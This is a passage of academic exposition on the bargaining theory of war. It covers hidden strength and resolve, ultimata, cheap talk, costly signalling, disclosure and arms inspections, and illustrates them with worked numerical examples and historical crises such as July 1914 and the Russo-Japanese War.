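Leventoğlu makes the same objection to reading too much into peaceful procedures. In her example, two countries with equal chances of winning dispute a prize worth 20. One has a known cost of war of 2, and the other has a hidden cost of either 1 or 5, with equal probability. An equal split would always keep the peace and give each side 10. If the first country sets the procedure, it can offer its opponent 6 instead. A high-cost opponent accepts, because war is worth only 5 to it, and the first country keeps 14. A low-cost opponent fights, which leaves the first country with 8. The first country averages 11 this way, more than the 10 it would get from an equal split, so it prefers to risk war.

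Her general result applies when one side has full bargaining power, meaning that it can choose any procedure that still lets the other side opt for war. If the side with this power lacks information about the other's costs or strength, and the other has two possible types, the best procedure it can choose leads to the same outcome as an ultimatum.

The outcome is different if the side with full power is also the side whose strength is hidden. Suppose A sets the procedure and knows whether p is 0.6 or 0.45, while B does not, and the costs are the usual 0.1 and 0.2. When the chance that A is strong is at least one third, both types of A make the same moderate demand, B learns nothing from it, and there is no war. When the chance is lower, a weak A demands 0.65, which B accepts, and a strong A demands 0.8, which B refuses one time in three. That risk is just enough to stop a weak A from copying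 the larger demand, because a two-thirds chance of getting 0.8 and a one-third chance of a war worth 0.35 also average 0.65.

If A is strong with a probability of 30%, the overall chance of war is therefore 10%. But if an A with full power doesn't know p and faces a B that is strong with a probability of 30%, A makes the demand that a strong B always refuses, so the chance of war is 30%. In Leventoğlu's model, hidden strength leads to war less often when the side that sets the terms knows it.

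Full bargaining power is an extreme assumption, since few parties to a real dispute can dictate both the terms and the bargaining procedure. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, B can make counteroffers and either side can go to war in any round. In the peaceful equilibria, both types of B either accept A's first offer or reject it and make the same counteroffer, which A accepts. The two types get the same payoff, as Fey and Ramsay's result requires. How often hidden resolve leads to war when strength is visible therefore depends a good deal on how bargaining power is shared.

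### Whether longer bargaining beats an ultimatum

Fey and Kenkel explain why B's refusals in back-and-forth bargaining reveal so little when only B has private information. All types of B that settle must get the same terms, because a type with worse terms would copy one with better terms. Types that would do better by fighting than by taking those terms go to war, so every outcome has a cutoff that separates them from the weaker or less resolved types that settle. A could have produced the same outcome with a single ultimatum.

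This result requires that chance play no part once bargaining has begun, that the parties not randomise between actions, and that the way they bargain leave the value of war unchanged. The last condition rules out surprise attacks and some kinds of nuclear brinkmanship.

Some procedures can still be less likely to end in war than others, because the matching ultimatum need not be the one A would have chosen. In Fey and Kenkel's version of alternating offers, A's opening demand is the smaller of its best ultimatum and 1/(1 + δ), where δ is what an agreement reached one round later is worth today. Take p = 0.5, with cA = 0.1 and cB anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The best ultimatum is 0.65. If both sides are very patient, δ is close to 1 and A demands only about 0.5. The chance of war falls from 37.5% to almost nothing, because A asks for less when B can make a counteroffer. Longer bargaining can therefore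 make war less likely, but Fey and Kenkel prove that no procedure gives A more than its best ultimatum does, even if the procedure involves chance or the threat of wasteful delays for B.

A might still want to make a better offer after a refusal, in which case the ultimatum would not be credible. Fey and Kenkel examine a game in which A can do this as often as it likes, and the outcome does not change. If B expected a better second offer, every type of B would refuse the first one. A would then learn nothing about B's type from the refusal, so it would face the same trade-off as before and have no reason to offer more.

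Their results on repeated offers assume that only B's payoff from war is hidden and that both sides lose something by delay. Any type of B that intends to fight then does so at once, and the other types settle at once because they have no fighting left to wait for. Delay can return if battles reveal information, if B's patience is hidden, or if the parties continue to enjoy their existing shares while they talk, as they do in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model. Fey and Ramsay infer that a peaceful settlement in a version of that model where both sides' costs of war are hidden would come in the first round, because later payoffs are worth less. That inference seems to require delay to waste something, but delay wastes nothing in that model.

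Fey and Kenkel also looked at 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007 and found no evidence that ultimata made war more likely. The theory predicts this if the side that chooses the bargaining procedure chooses well, because an ultimatum is always among its best choices and any equally good choice carries the same risk of war. But finding no correlation is weak support for the theory, because a noisy measure could produce the same result.

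### Mutual optimism and who can start a war

The results for hidden strength help settle the dispute over whether mutual optimism can cause war between rational parties. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot, but their argument assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it.

In the example with tA and tB, suppose that the settlement would be an equal split and that each side chooses war if its strength is above 0.5. A type of A just above 0.5 should negotiate, even though it is about as strong as the average B. Its choice has an effect only if B has also chosen war, in which case tB is between 0.5 and 1. Against those opponents A's chance of winning is about 0.4, and after its cost it gets 0.3, which is worse than half the prize. Raising the cutoff doesn't help, because the weakest type that chooses war always faces opponents at least as strong as itself.

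Across all the pairs of types that would end up fighting, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and both sides lose something by fighting. On average they get less than 1 between them, while a settlement would have given them exactly 1, so choosing war cannot have been right for both.

Requiring agreements to be voluntary builds Slantchev and Tarar's objection into the model, because either side can then choose war alone. Fey and Ramsay call their later results a complement to the argument about mutual optimism. Under this requirement, peace cannot be guaranteed when strength is hidden and the losses from fighting are small enough. This result also covers the case where both sides have private information, which Slantchev and Tarar's model leaves out.

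So the disagreement is mostly about who can start a war. Fey and Ramsay give Pearl Harbor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as clear examples of one side choosing force on its own, and the later assumption, that one side can start a war alone, seems to describe most conflicts better. Under that assumption, only part of Blainey's thesis holds. If strong types on both sides each put their chances of winning at 70%, no procedure can guarantee peace, but the wars that follow need not be between two optimists. In the ultimatum example with hidden strength, a strong B fights because A has asked for too much, and A may have been quite unsure of winning.

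### How much depends on the assumptions

The split has to be exactly p to 1 − p only if costs can reach zero, though even a very small chance of such costs is enough. The rule that all types must get the same payoff holds whether or not costs can reach zero. Suppose again that p is 0.6 and cB is between 0.1 and 0.3. A demands 0.7 and every type of B accepts the remaining 0.3, so there is no war even though A gets more than p.

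Costs that are always above zero also allow for some error in estimating p. If each side loses at least 0.05 by fighting, an arbitrator's estimate can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction without giving anyone a reason to fight. If costs can be zero, any error gives some type a reason to prefer war.

Another assumption is that settlements are efficient, meaning that they divide the whole prize without waste. Fey and Ramsay report that their main results hold without this assumption, including when the parties fight for a while before they settle. The threshold for hidden strength still holds because waste leaves less of the prize to satisfy the two strongest types, so it can't make peace easier to guarantee.

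The assumption of independent types means that a side cannot infer anything about the other side's type from its own. Rivals that arm in response to each other would violate it, because a strong country would have reason to expect a strong opponent. Such correlation changes what the strongest types expect when strength is hidden, but it does not affect whether peace is possible when only costs are hidden, because every type then accepts the split at p whatever it believes about the other side.

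In a simpler case, each side is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and p is 0.5 if they match, 0.9 if only A is strong and 0.1 if only B is. If the types are independent, a strong side expects to win with probability 0.7, and the total cost needed to guarantee peace is 0.4, as before. Positive correlation makes peace easier to guarantee. If a strong side meets a strong opponent four times in five, it expects to win with probability 0.58, and the necessary cost falls to 0.16. Negative correlation makes peace harder to guarantee. If a strong side meets a strong opponent only one time in five, its expected probability of winning is 0.82, and the necessary cost rises to 0.64.

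Correlated types might also let a procedure check one side's claim against the other's. If strong sides usually meet strong opponents, a weak A that claims to be strong will usually be facing a weak B, and the two claims will not match. If the procedure penalised A for a mismatch, an honest strong type would be penalised less often than a bluffer, so the two would no longer have to expect the same share. This would not work with independent types, because the honest strong type and the bluffer would be penalised equally often.

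If the parties always settle and divide the whole prize, B receives whatever A loses, so B has a reason to distort its own claim. The two sides are in effect playing a fixed-sum game in which their claims are the moves. In such a game, each side can randomize its claims in a way that guarantees it a certain average share, whatever the other side does. Every type can do this, so no type expects less than that share. The shares that A and B can guarantee themselves add up to the whole prize, so no type expects more either. The rule of equal shares therefore still holds under correlation, at least when the number of types is finite and every pair of them can occur.

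Penalties would work only if they went to an outsider, destroyed part of the prize or brought some risk of war. Their size is limited because each side can veto a settlement and will fight if the settlement leaves it worse off than war would. Once both types are known, A's share must stay between p − cA and p + cB. With costs of 0.1 and 0.2, A's best and worst possible shares differ by at most 0.3. A contract that bound the parties before they knew its terms could impose much larger penalties for false claims, but two states in a crisis have no one to enforce it.

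## Bluffing and signalling about resolve when strength is visible

When both sides can see p, a party has less to gain by bluffing. It can still gain by lying about its resolve, but no longer by lying about its strength.

### How much a lie can win

B's answer to a demand depends only on p + cB, the most it would concede. In the extended example, p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and cB anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so B's limit could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1. The width of that range, 0.8, measures what a lie could win if A believed it. A weak and irresolute B would present itself as strong and resolute. Once A can see p, only cB is in doubt and the range is 0.4 wide. (The figure of 0.8 is slightly too high, because A cannot demand more than the whole prize. The most that a lie could really win is 0.7.)

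The part that concerns resolve is 0.4 in both cases, so visible strength does not make lying about resolve more profitable. It can still change what B lies about. Suppose p is 0.5 and cB is 0.2, so B would concede up to 0.7. If A can see neither number, B can try to lower the demand to 0.5 by claiming either that p is only 0.3 or that fighting would cost it nothing. Making both claims might lower the demand to 0.3. If A can see p, B can lie only about its costs, so a party that used to exaggerate its army's strength may start to exaggerate its determination instead.

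A rational A does not simply believe such claims, so B's actual benefit from private information is smaller. If A knew everything, B would get about 0.30 on average. B gets 0.393 when both strength and resolve are hidden, and 0.378 when only resolve is hidden. Making strength visible therefore leaves B with more than four fifths of the benefit, even though it halves the range of possible lies. Most of this benefit doesn't require a successful lie, because A fears a refusal and so asks for less than many types of B would concede.

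### Why talk changes nothing in an ultimatum

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty and cannot be checked. Fearon adds it to his model by letting B announce anything before A chooses a demand. He proves that if A does not randomise, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

The proof works by contradiction. Let p be 0.6, and suppose that one announcement by B led A to demand 0.65 and another led A to demand 0.8. Every type of B that would accept 0.8 would make the first announcement, so only types that meant to fight would make the second. A demand of 0.8 would then certainly lead to war, which is worth 0.5 to A. But A could get 0.6 by making a demand that every type accepts, so it would not demand 0.8.

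Fearon's result allows an announcement to change A's beliefs, as long as it does not change what A demands. He suspected that the result also holds when A can randomise, but he could not prove it.

### When the size of a demand is informative

Costless statements can reveal resolve under other bargaining rules. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) presents a model in which both sides still know p, but A's demand is only a statement. B then chooses one of three possible settlements, and A decides whether to accept it or fight.

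As a constructed example, let those settlements give A 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and let p be 0.6. A's cost of fighting is 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05. Three quarters of Bs are resolute, with a cost of 0.05, and the rest have a cost of 0.2. If A demands 0.7, only an irresolute B agrees, and a resolute B offers 0.3 instead. If A demands 0.5, both types of B agree, provided they think A is unlikely to be the least resolved type. (Trager varies how much each side values the compromises instead of its cost of fighting, but the reasoning is the same.)

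| A's cost of fighting | A's payoff from war | A's average payoff if it demands 0.5 | A's average payoff if it demands 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55, by fighting | 0.588 |

Only the most resolved type of A gains by demanding 0.7, so B can infer from that demand that A is the most resolved type. The least resolved A could also demand 0.7 without having to fight afterwards, but it doesn't because it would usually end up with 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. If more than a third of Bs were irresolute, the middle type of A would also demand 0.7, and B would learn less from the demand.

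Trager identifies two conditions for this kind of signalling. A party that asks for a compromise must keep some of the benefit of avoiding war, and a larger demand must be less likely to succeed even when the other side believes it. An ultimatum does not meet the first condition, because the side making the offer takes the whole benefit.

War still sometimes occurs in the example, because the most resolved A fights a resolute B. This fits Fey and Ramsay's rule that resolve can bring a larger share only if there is some chance of war. Trager proves that when A is unlikely to be the least resolved type, this kind of talk never makes war more likely and sometimes makes it less likely.

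Trager opens with a case from 1859, when Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm. Austria rejected a compromise in which it would also pull its troops back from the border, and the British ambassador concluded that it would not agree to any such compromise. In Trager's reading, Austria showed how much the larger demand mattered to it by giving up a deal that Piedmont was much more likely to accept. He adds that other factors certainly affected the ambassador's view.

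In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and all of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the country, which would not have given Iraq time to take its equipment. By then Iraq largely believed that the United States would fight for Kuwait's independence, but did not know whether it would fight over the timetable. Since Iraq was very unlikely to accept the faster timetable, insisting on it made sense only if the United States considered it important.

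The model's three fixed settlements leave gaps between them that a finely divisible prize would not have. Trager gets the same result with a divisible prize, but only under a suitable procedure. In his version, both sides name a settlement at the same time, and the status quo remains unless their choices match. The mechanism seems most plausible when a dispute has a few obvious outcomes and neither side can dictate terms.

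Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds that costless signals can have large effects when two issues are at stake. A threat over one issue is generally most convincing when the threatened state is thought to be highly resolved on that issue and not irresolute on the other.

### Threats with consequences and reputations

A private threat can also reveal resolve if it might provoke a damaging response. In 1876 Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through diplomatic channels that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that Russia believed the reply because both sides knew that even a tacit threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

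A threatened state may respond by building arms, mobilising or striking first. A less resolved state that copied a highly resolved state's threat would risk these responses over something it was not willing to fight for. But the same risk gives a highly resolved state a reason to understate its resolve, since a warning would give its opponent time to prepare. Trager shows that war can result even when the opponent would have given way if warned.

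Concern for reputation can also discourage bluffing. In Anne Sartori's work, which Trager describes, states hesitate to bluff because they want others to believe them in later disputes. The earlier example with two types of B illustrates how much B must stand to lose in those disputes. A successful bluff raises an irresolute B's share from 0.2 to 0.35. If A calls one bluff in four, B gains 0.75 × 0.15, or about 0.11, on average. Honesty is then better only if B would lose at least 0.45 in later disputes after being caught, three times what a successful bluff gains. Trager thinks reputation has been an important force in diplomacy, but he lists several scholars who doubt it.

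A party can build a reputation for resolve, which is different from a reputation for honesty, by refusing demands it could tolerate. In Sechser's model of repeated disputes, this made A lower its first demand but did not change when A would risk war. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, finds the same in a two-period model where fights can end in stalemate. With the usual costs and one fight in five ending in stalemate, A takes the risk if the chance that B is resolute is below 0.3. That threshold is the same with one period or two, and whether or not A can promise to keep its present offer.

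If accepting an offer would reveal that B is irresolute and bring a larger demand later, B asks for more now to compensate, and A expects to recover that amount later. By fighting, B could hope to survive into the second period with a reputation for resolve, but this prospect is worth the same to both types, so it raises what each asks for by the same amount. A's possible gain and loss from the larger demand are therefore unchanged.

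Debs uses this result to argue against the view that weak states fight strong ones to gain a reputation for toughness. He objects that an earlier version of the argument, also by Sechser, requires the two sides to disagree about how likely another dispute is. He adds that standard models suggest the stronger side should care more about its reputation because it has more commitments to protect.

### Three ways to pay for credibility

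In the ultimatum with two types of B, a resolute B has no reason to send a costly signal, even one that an irresolute B could not copy, because it would gain nothing by being believed. If the signal convinced A, A would demand 0.65 and leave B with 0.35, the same as B would get from a war.

Suppose instead that B holds something that A wants. A decides whether to challenge B, which then either gives way or fights. Both know that B would win a fight with probability 0.4. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 10, and only B knows the prize's value to it, v. B's expected payoff is 0.4v − 10 from fighting and zero from giving way, so it will fight if v is above 25. For now, assume that A will challenge B only if it expects B to give way.

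B could spend money before A decides, which is known as sinking costs. If v is 20, B would lose by spending more than 20, even if that convinced A to leave it alone. If v is 50, being left alone is worth 50 and a fight is worth 10, so B would spend up to 40. Any sum between 20 and 40 therefore separates the two types. A resolute B has to spend at least twice what a fight would cost it, and is willing to because a fight would also carry a 60% chance of losing the prize.

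*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* (Slantchev 2004) reviews this mechanism and its main alternative, tying hands. Slantchev quotes Robert McNamara, a US defence secretary during the Cold War, who argued that nobody would spend $2 billion to strengthen a nuclear deterrent they had decided never to use. Slantchev replies that such spending reveals resolve only if it is large relative to a country's wealth, and that some countries may be too rich to signal this way.

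Money already spent does not affect B's later choice between fighting and giving way, so sinking costs does not directly make war more likely. But if A comes to expect this signal, A may treat its absence as a sign of weak resolve. A would then challenge a resolute B that could not raise the money, and B would fight.

B ties its hands when it does something that would make it worse off if it later gave way. Fearon's main example is a public commitment that a leader's own citizens would punish the leader for breaking, and these penalties are called audience costs. Suppose B would lose 20 by giving way after such a commitment. Every type of B would then rather fight than give way, because even a B that placed no value on the prize would lose only 10 by fighting. If A were never willing to fight, every B would make the commitment, so A would learn nothing about v but would still leave B alone.

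The commitment reveals resolve only if some As are willing to fight. Let half of them be hard, meaning that they challenge B whatever it does, and let v be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. A committed B keeps the prize if A is soft and has to fight if A is hard, for an average of

0.5v + 0.5(0.4v − 10) = 0.7v − 5.

This is positive if v is above about 7.1. A less resolved B does not make the commitment, because it would risk fighting for something it hardly values. But Bs with values between 7.1 and 25 do make it, and a hard A then draws them into wars they would otherwise have avoided.

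Commitments raise the chance of war with a hard A from 50% to about 86%, but can reduce it to zero with a soft A. If a soft A would have challenged every B without commitments, the overall chance of war falls from 50% to 43%. But if four in five As are hard, it rises to 55%. Tying hands can therefore prevent or cause wars, depending on how many opponents are bluffing.

The third method is to run a risk of war that neither side fully controls. The economist Thomas Schelling compared it to two climbers roped together near a cliff, one of whom moves closer to the edge. In a nuclear crisis, suppose that A gives way if B accepts a probability r of a disaster that would cost B 100, with no prize for anyone. B then gets

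(1 − r)v − 100r.

If v is 20, B accepts a risk of up to one in six, and if v is 50, up to one in three. The more resolved B therefore has to accept a risk of more than one in six to set itself apart. In this case, B signals its resolve by accepting a risk of war. The calculation does not include the chance of winning a conventional fight, so visible military strength would make little difference.

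In Powell's model of such a contest in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, the less resolved state sometimes prevails. In his model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail, and reducing misperception about resolve may make a crisis less stable.

### Signals that also change strength

Many of the signals that states send in a crisis also change their chance of winning a war. When a state mobilises its army, it spends money it cannot get back and becomes more likely to win. Slantchev argues that mobilisation therefore both sinks costs and ties hands, while nearly all earlier models included only one of these effects.

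In the example, suppose B can spend 3 on mobilising to raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. It will then fight if 0.6v is greater than 10, which means v is above about 16.7. A B with v = 20 would have given way before mobilising but will now fight. It is more willing to fight because it is more likely to win. Its resolve is the same, since neither its cost of fighting nor the value it places on the prize has changed.

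In Slantchev's model, states that place little value on the prize do not mobilise or fight. Those that value it moderately mobilise and attack. Those that value it most mobilise enough to make the opponent give up, so they do not fight either. Banks had found that a party's risk of war never falls as its expected payoff from war rises, but he assumed that parties could not change that payoff themselves.

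Slantchev also finds that hidden resolve can lead to war even if it does not stay hidden. Uncertainty early in a crisis can lead both sides to mobilise enough to make fighting worthwhile but not enough to make the other back down. By the time they fight, neither is uncertain about the other. His example is China's entry into the Korean War. He also points out that military moves tie a leader's hands even without a domestic audience, which weakens the argument that democracies are better at signalling resolve.

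Visible arms can therefore be a poor guide to resolve. Spending 3 on mobilisation suggests that B values the prize at more than 3, but B would fight only if it valued the prize at well above 3. If the arms are useful in other disputes, the spending is even weaker evidence of B's resolve in this one.

A refusal to back down is better evidence of resolve, and visible strength makes the refusal easier to interpret. If B's chance of winning is q, B will fight only if v is above 10/q.

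| B's visible chance of winning | Lowest v at which B fights | Average v of the Bs that fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.80 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

A strong B might fight for something it values little, but a visibly weak B that is willing to fight must care a great deal about the prize. This inference is safe only if B actually fights or takes a step it would regret if it later gave way. A verbal refusal is not enough, because B could make one without being willing to fight.

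### July 1914

The Russian warning to Germany in July 1914 shows how easily a state can dismiss cheap talk. When the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July, Berlin had already decided what such a warning would mean, because the German secretary of state had predicted bluster three days earlier. Russia would have said the same whether or not it was prepared to fight, so the warning had little effect.

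German leaders also worried that others would misread Germany's signals. On 26 July their ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told an assistant that France and Britain might promise to support Russia without believing that German mobilisation meant war. He said they might take it for a bluff and "answer with a counterbluff".

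Bethmann Hollweg hid how strongly Germany backed Austria because revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have understood the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July. By then, military and diplomatic moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

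The early warnings were easy to ignore, and the stronger one came when it had become hard to back down. With more accurate information about the size of the Russian army, Berlin still would not have known whether Russia would use it to defend Serbia, or what Britain would do.

Along with hidden resolve, fear of Russia's growing strength helped cause the war, because it made German leaders more willing to risk fighting in 1914 than later. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia.

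### Learning by fighting

In most of the models so far, bargaining ends when war begins, but real opponents can keep making offers while they fight. What they learn from the fighting depends on which information was hidden.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that A loses a battle 60% of the time against a strong B and 30% of the time against a weak one. After one defeat, A should put the chance that B is strong at two thirds, and after two defeats, at 80%. If A already knows B's strength, it learns nothing about B's resolve from battle results, because a resolute B is no more likely to win a given battle than an irresolute one.

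A can still learn from B's decision to continue. If a resolute B always fights another round and an irresolute one does so half the time, A's estimate of the chance that B is resolute rises from 50% to about 67% after one round and 80% after two. These are the same numbers as before, but B has more control over this evidence, because an irresolute B can choose to fight another round if it is willing to accept the losses, whereas a weak B cannot choose to win a battle.

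How long an irresolute B should pretend to be resolute depends on how soon A will improve its offer. With p = 0.6 and B's cost of war either 0.2 or 0.05, an irresolute B would accept a share of 0.2, while a resolute B needs 0.35. Suppose A offers 0.2 and will raise its offer to 0.35 if B fights another round. If that round costs an irresolute B only 0.01, B will refuse the first offer and fight. A therefore has to offer at least 0.34 immediately to get an irresolute B to settle. It might as well offer 0.35, which a resolute B would also accept, and keep 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it expects from a war.

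When only resolve is hidden and the time between offers is very short, the side making offers gives the most generous terms almost at once, and the war ends. Debs describes this general result, which draws on Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*. It is a version of the Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling a durable good has to compete with its own future prices.

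Hidden strength can make a war last longer. If A's chance of winning is 0.3 against a strong B and 0.9 against a weak one, and the costs of war are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, a strong B will not accept less than 0.5. Conceding that much to a weak B would leave A with 0.5, though it could expect 0.8 from fighting, so A will want proof of strength before it makes such an offer. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2026) show that a strong B may have to fight for a long time to prove its strength, and they derive a minimum for the expected length of the war.

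The war lasts even longer if A cannot commit to keeping its terms once B has accepted them. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) considers a government that can lower its later offers to rebels who reveal weakness by accepting an earlier one. The government may then be unable to use offers to find out which rebels are weak, which helps explain why opponents in nearly all wars fight for long periods without making serious offers.

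Visible strength would remove this reason for a long war, but wars over resolve could still start and might not end quickly. If an irresolute B would lose more than 0.15 from each round in the earlier example, it would accept 0.2 rather than wait for 0.35, so A could gain by making the low offer first. A resolute B would then have to fight at least one round. The prediction of almost immediate peace applies only when offers are frequent and each round of fighting causes small losses.

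Debs uses the Pacific War of 1941–1945 to show how learning about capabilities and learning about resolve can both encourage a war. In his model, a strong country makes a harsh offer because it hopes its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weak country refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then find that the strong one lacks the resolve to continue. If the weak country's capabilities had been visible from the start, the strong one would have known how likely a collapse was, but the weak country could still have hoped that its opponent would tire of the war.

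## Why parties hide or disclose their strength

In most of the models so far, whether A can see B's strength is fixed. In practice, B can often choose. It can invite foreign officers to its exercises or let inspectors into its bases, or it can keep its forces out of sight. Whether A sees B's strength therefore depends partly on what B gains or loses by showing it.

### Unravelling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when others can check their statements, people may disclose everything they know even though nobody can make them. Zhang (2022) writes that such messages "can be vague but can never be wrong".

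Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.5 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak (so A's chance, p, is 0.5 or 0.7). The two cases are equally likely, and only B knows which is true. A neutral arbitrator gives B a share equal to B's expected chance of winning. If B never discloses its strength, it gets 0.4 whether it is strong or weak. But a strong B can get 0.5 by opening its bases to inspectors, so it will. The arbitrator can then infer that a B with closed bases is weak, and gives it 0.3.

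With three equally likely types, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, disclosure happens in steps. The strongest type discloses because it would get only the average, 0.4, by staying silent. That lowers the average of the silent types to 0.35, so the middle type discloses too, and silence then identifies the weakest. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling depends on proof, and B usually cannot prove its resolve. A therefore cannot infer from B's silence that B is irresolute, because a resolute B would have no proof to offer either.

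Doubt about whether B has any proof weakens the process even for strength. Suppose half of all strong Bs have no way to prove their strength. The Bs who stay silent are then the weak ones and the strong ones without proof, and their average chance of winning is about 0.37. A weak B can stay silent and get 0.37 instead of 0.3.

### When showing strength reduces it

Disclosure can also weaken the party that makes it. An inspector who counts B's missiles also learns where they are. Suppose a strong B's chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 if it opened its bases. It would get 0.35 by disclosing and 0.40 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and the weak B does too.

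Disclosure is also a possible outcome here. If the arbitrator took silence as a sign of weakness, a silent B would get 0.30, so a strong B would rather disclose and get 0.35. When the loss from disclosure is between 0.1 and 0.2, silence and disclosure are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how the arbitrator interprets silence. A strong B always discloses if the loss is smaller than 0.1 and never does if it is larger than 0.2.

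*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies managers disclosing information to investors, gives a general version of the upper limit. Full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when every manager would do at least as well by disclosing, after costs, as by being taken for the worst type.

The two obstacles can also prevent disclosure together when neither would alone. If half of strong Bs have no proof, a silent B gets at least 0.37, even when every strong B that can disclose does so. Disclosing gives B only 0.35, so silence is the only equilibrium.

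### Japan before 1904

In 1903 Japan and Russia negotiated over Korea and Manchuria. According to Fearon, Russia refused to compromise largely because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan would have put its plan of attack at risk by proving them wrong beforehand. On the night of 8 February 1904, Japanese destroyers launched a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

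The arbitrator example only partly fits the case of Russia and Japan. In the example, a silent B gets an average settlement, but Russia treated Japan as weak, and Japan's silence gained it little in the negotiations and helped it only in the war. Suppose a silent B can expect only 0.30 from a settlement. A strong B gets 0.35 if it discloses its strength and 0.5 − cB if it hides its strength and fights. If cB is below 0.15, it prefers to hide its strength and fight, even though an equal split would have been better for both sides.

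Lindsey's point that leaders can often prove their strength with little loss does not help much here, because a plan for a surprise attack, unlike a secret treaty, loses its value once a rival has read it. Another cause of the Russo-Japanese War was that Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway. The railway would let Russia move more troops to the east, so Japan had a reason to fight early whatever Russia believed about the Japanese army.

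### Feigned weakness

Japan hardly needed to pretend to be weak, since Russia already underestimated it. But a strong party can do more than stay silent about its strength; it can act weak. A research grant abstract on Grantome explains why this looks irrational. If the opponent is fooled, it concedes nothing, and the strong party has to fight a costly war that it might have avoided.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains why a strong party might hide its strength, using an ultimatum model in which surprise helps in battle. A strong party would like its opponent to think it strong while they bargain and weak if they fight. Since it cannot have both, it may choose to look weak during the bargaining to gain an advantage in the war.

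Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China preferred a diplomatic solution, yet it moved its troops into North Korea in secret. In slides for a 2008 talk, Slantchev quotes Schelling, who wrote that the surprise attack had "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence."

Unravelling depends on A inferring weakness from silence. If strong parties sometimes hide their strength, as Slantchev argues, silence is not good evidence of weakness. If A treats it as good evidence anyway, A will make large demands of some opponents that are well prepared to fight.

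A state can also prove its strength by giving some of it up. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) presents a model in which strong states deliberately make themselves less effective in combat, which reduces the risk of war without lowering their demands. This works because a handicap hurts a strong state less than it would hurt a weak state that imitated it. This condition seems unlikely to hold when a state's strength comes mainly from a secret plan, since revealing the plan would hurt the strong state most.

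### Inspections

Arms control faces the same difficulty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping to an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

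Suppose A will limit its forces only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching B if it cheats, which requires access to 60% of B's sites. The agreement would save B 0.1 in arms spending. If opening every site would reduce B's security by 0.15, opening 60% of them reduces it by 0.09, and the agreement is worthwhile for B. If opening every site would reduce B's security by 0.2, opening 60% reduces it by 0.12, and B refuses. B would accept inspections of fewer than half its sites, but that would not reassure A.

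B may refuse inspections even if it is complying with the agreement, because the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to compliance. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that B is cheating, although A may find that hard to believe.

### Arming in secret and in the open

B also chooses how strong to be. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori model two states that start with no private information and then each build up forces that the other can't see. Each wants the other to be unsure of its strength, so their own choices create uncertainty and a risk of war.

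Suppose B has a 0.3 chance of winning, which it can raise to 0.5 by spending 0.1 on arms. The costs of fighting are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and A makes an ultimatum. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would demand 0.9 and leave B with 0.1. B could then do better by arming in secret and fighting, which would bring it 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. If A were sure that B had armed, it would demand only 0.7. B could then do better by not arming, since it would still get 0.3 and would save the 0.1. B would do the opposite of whatever A was sure of, so in equilibrium B has to be unpredictable about arming.

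In equilibrium B arms 40% of the time. A is then indifferent between the two demands, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. A makes the larger demand half the time, which leaves B indifferent about arming. War breaks out when an armed B faces the larger demand, which happens 20% of the time.

If A can see B's arms, it demands 0.7 from an armed B and 0.9 from an unarmed one. There is no war, and B now always arms because arming leaves it with 0.2 instead of 0.1.

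| Constructed example | Chance that B arms | Chance of war | Average spending on arms | Average loss from war | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret arming | 40% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Visible arming | 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

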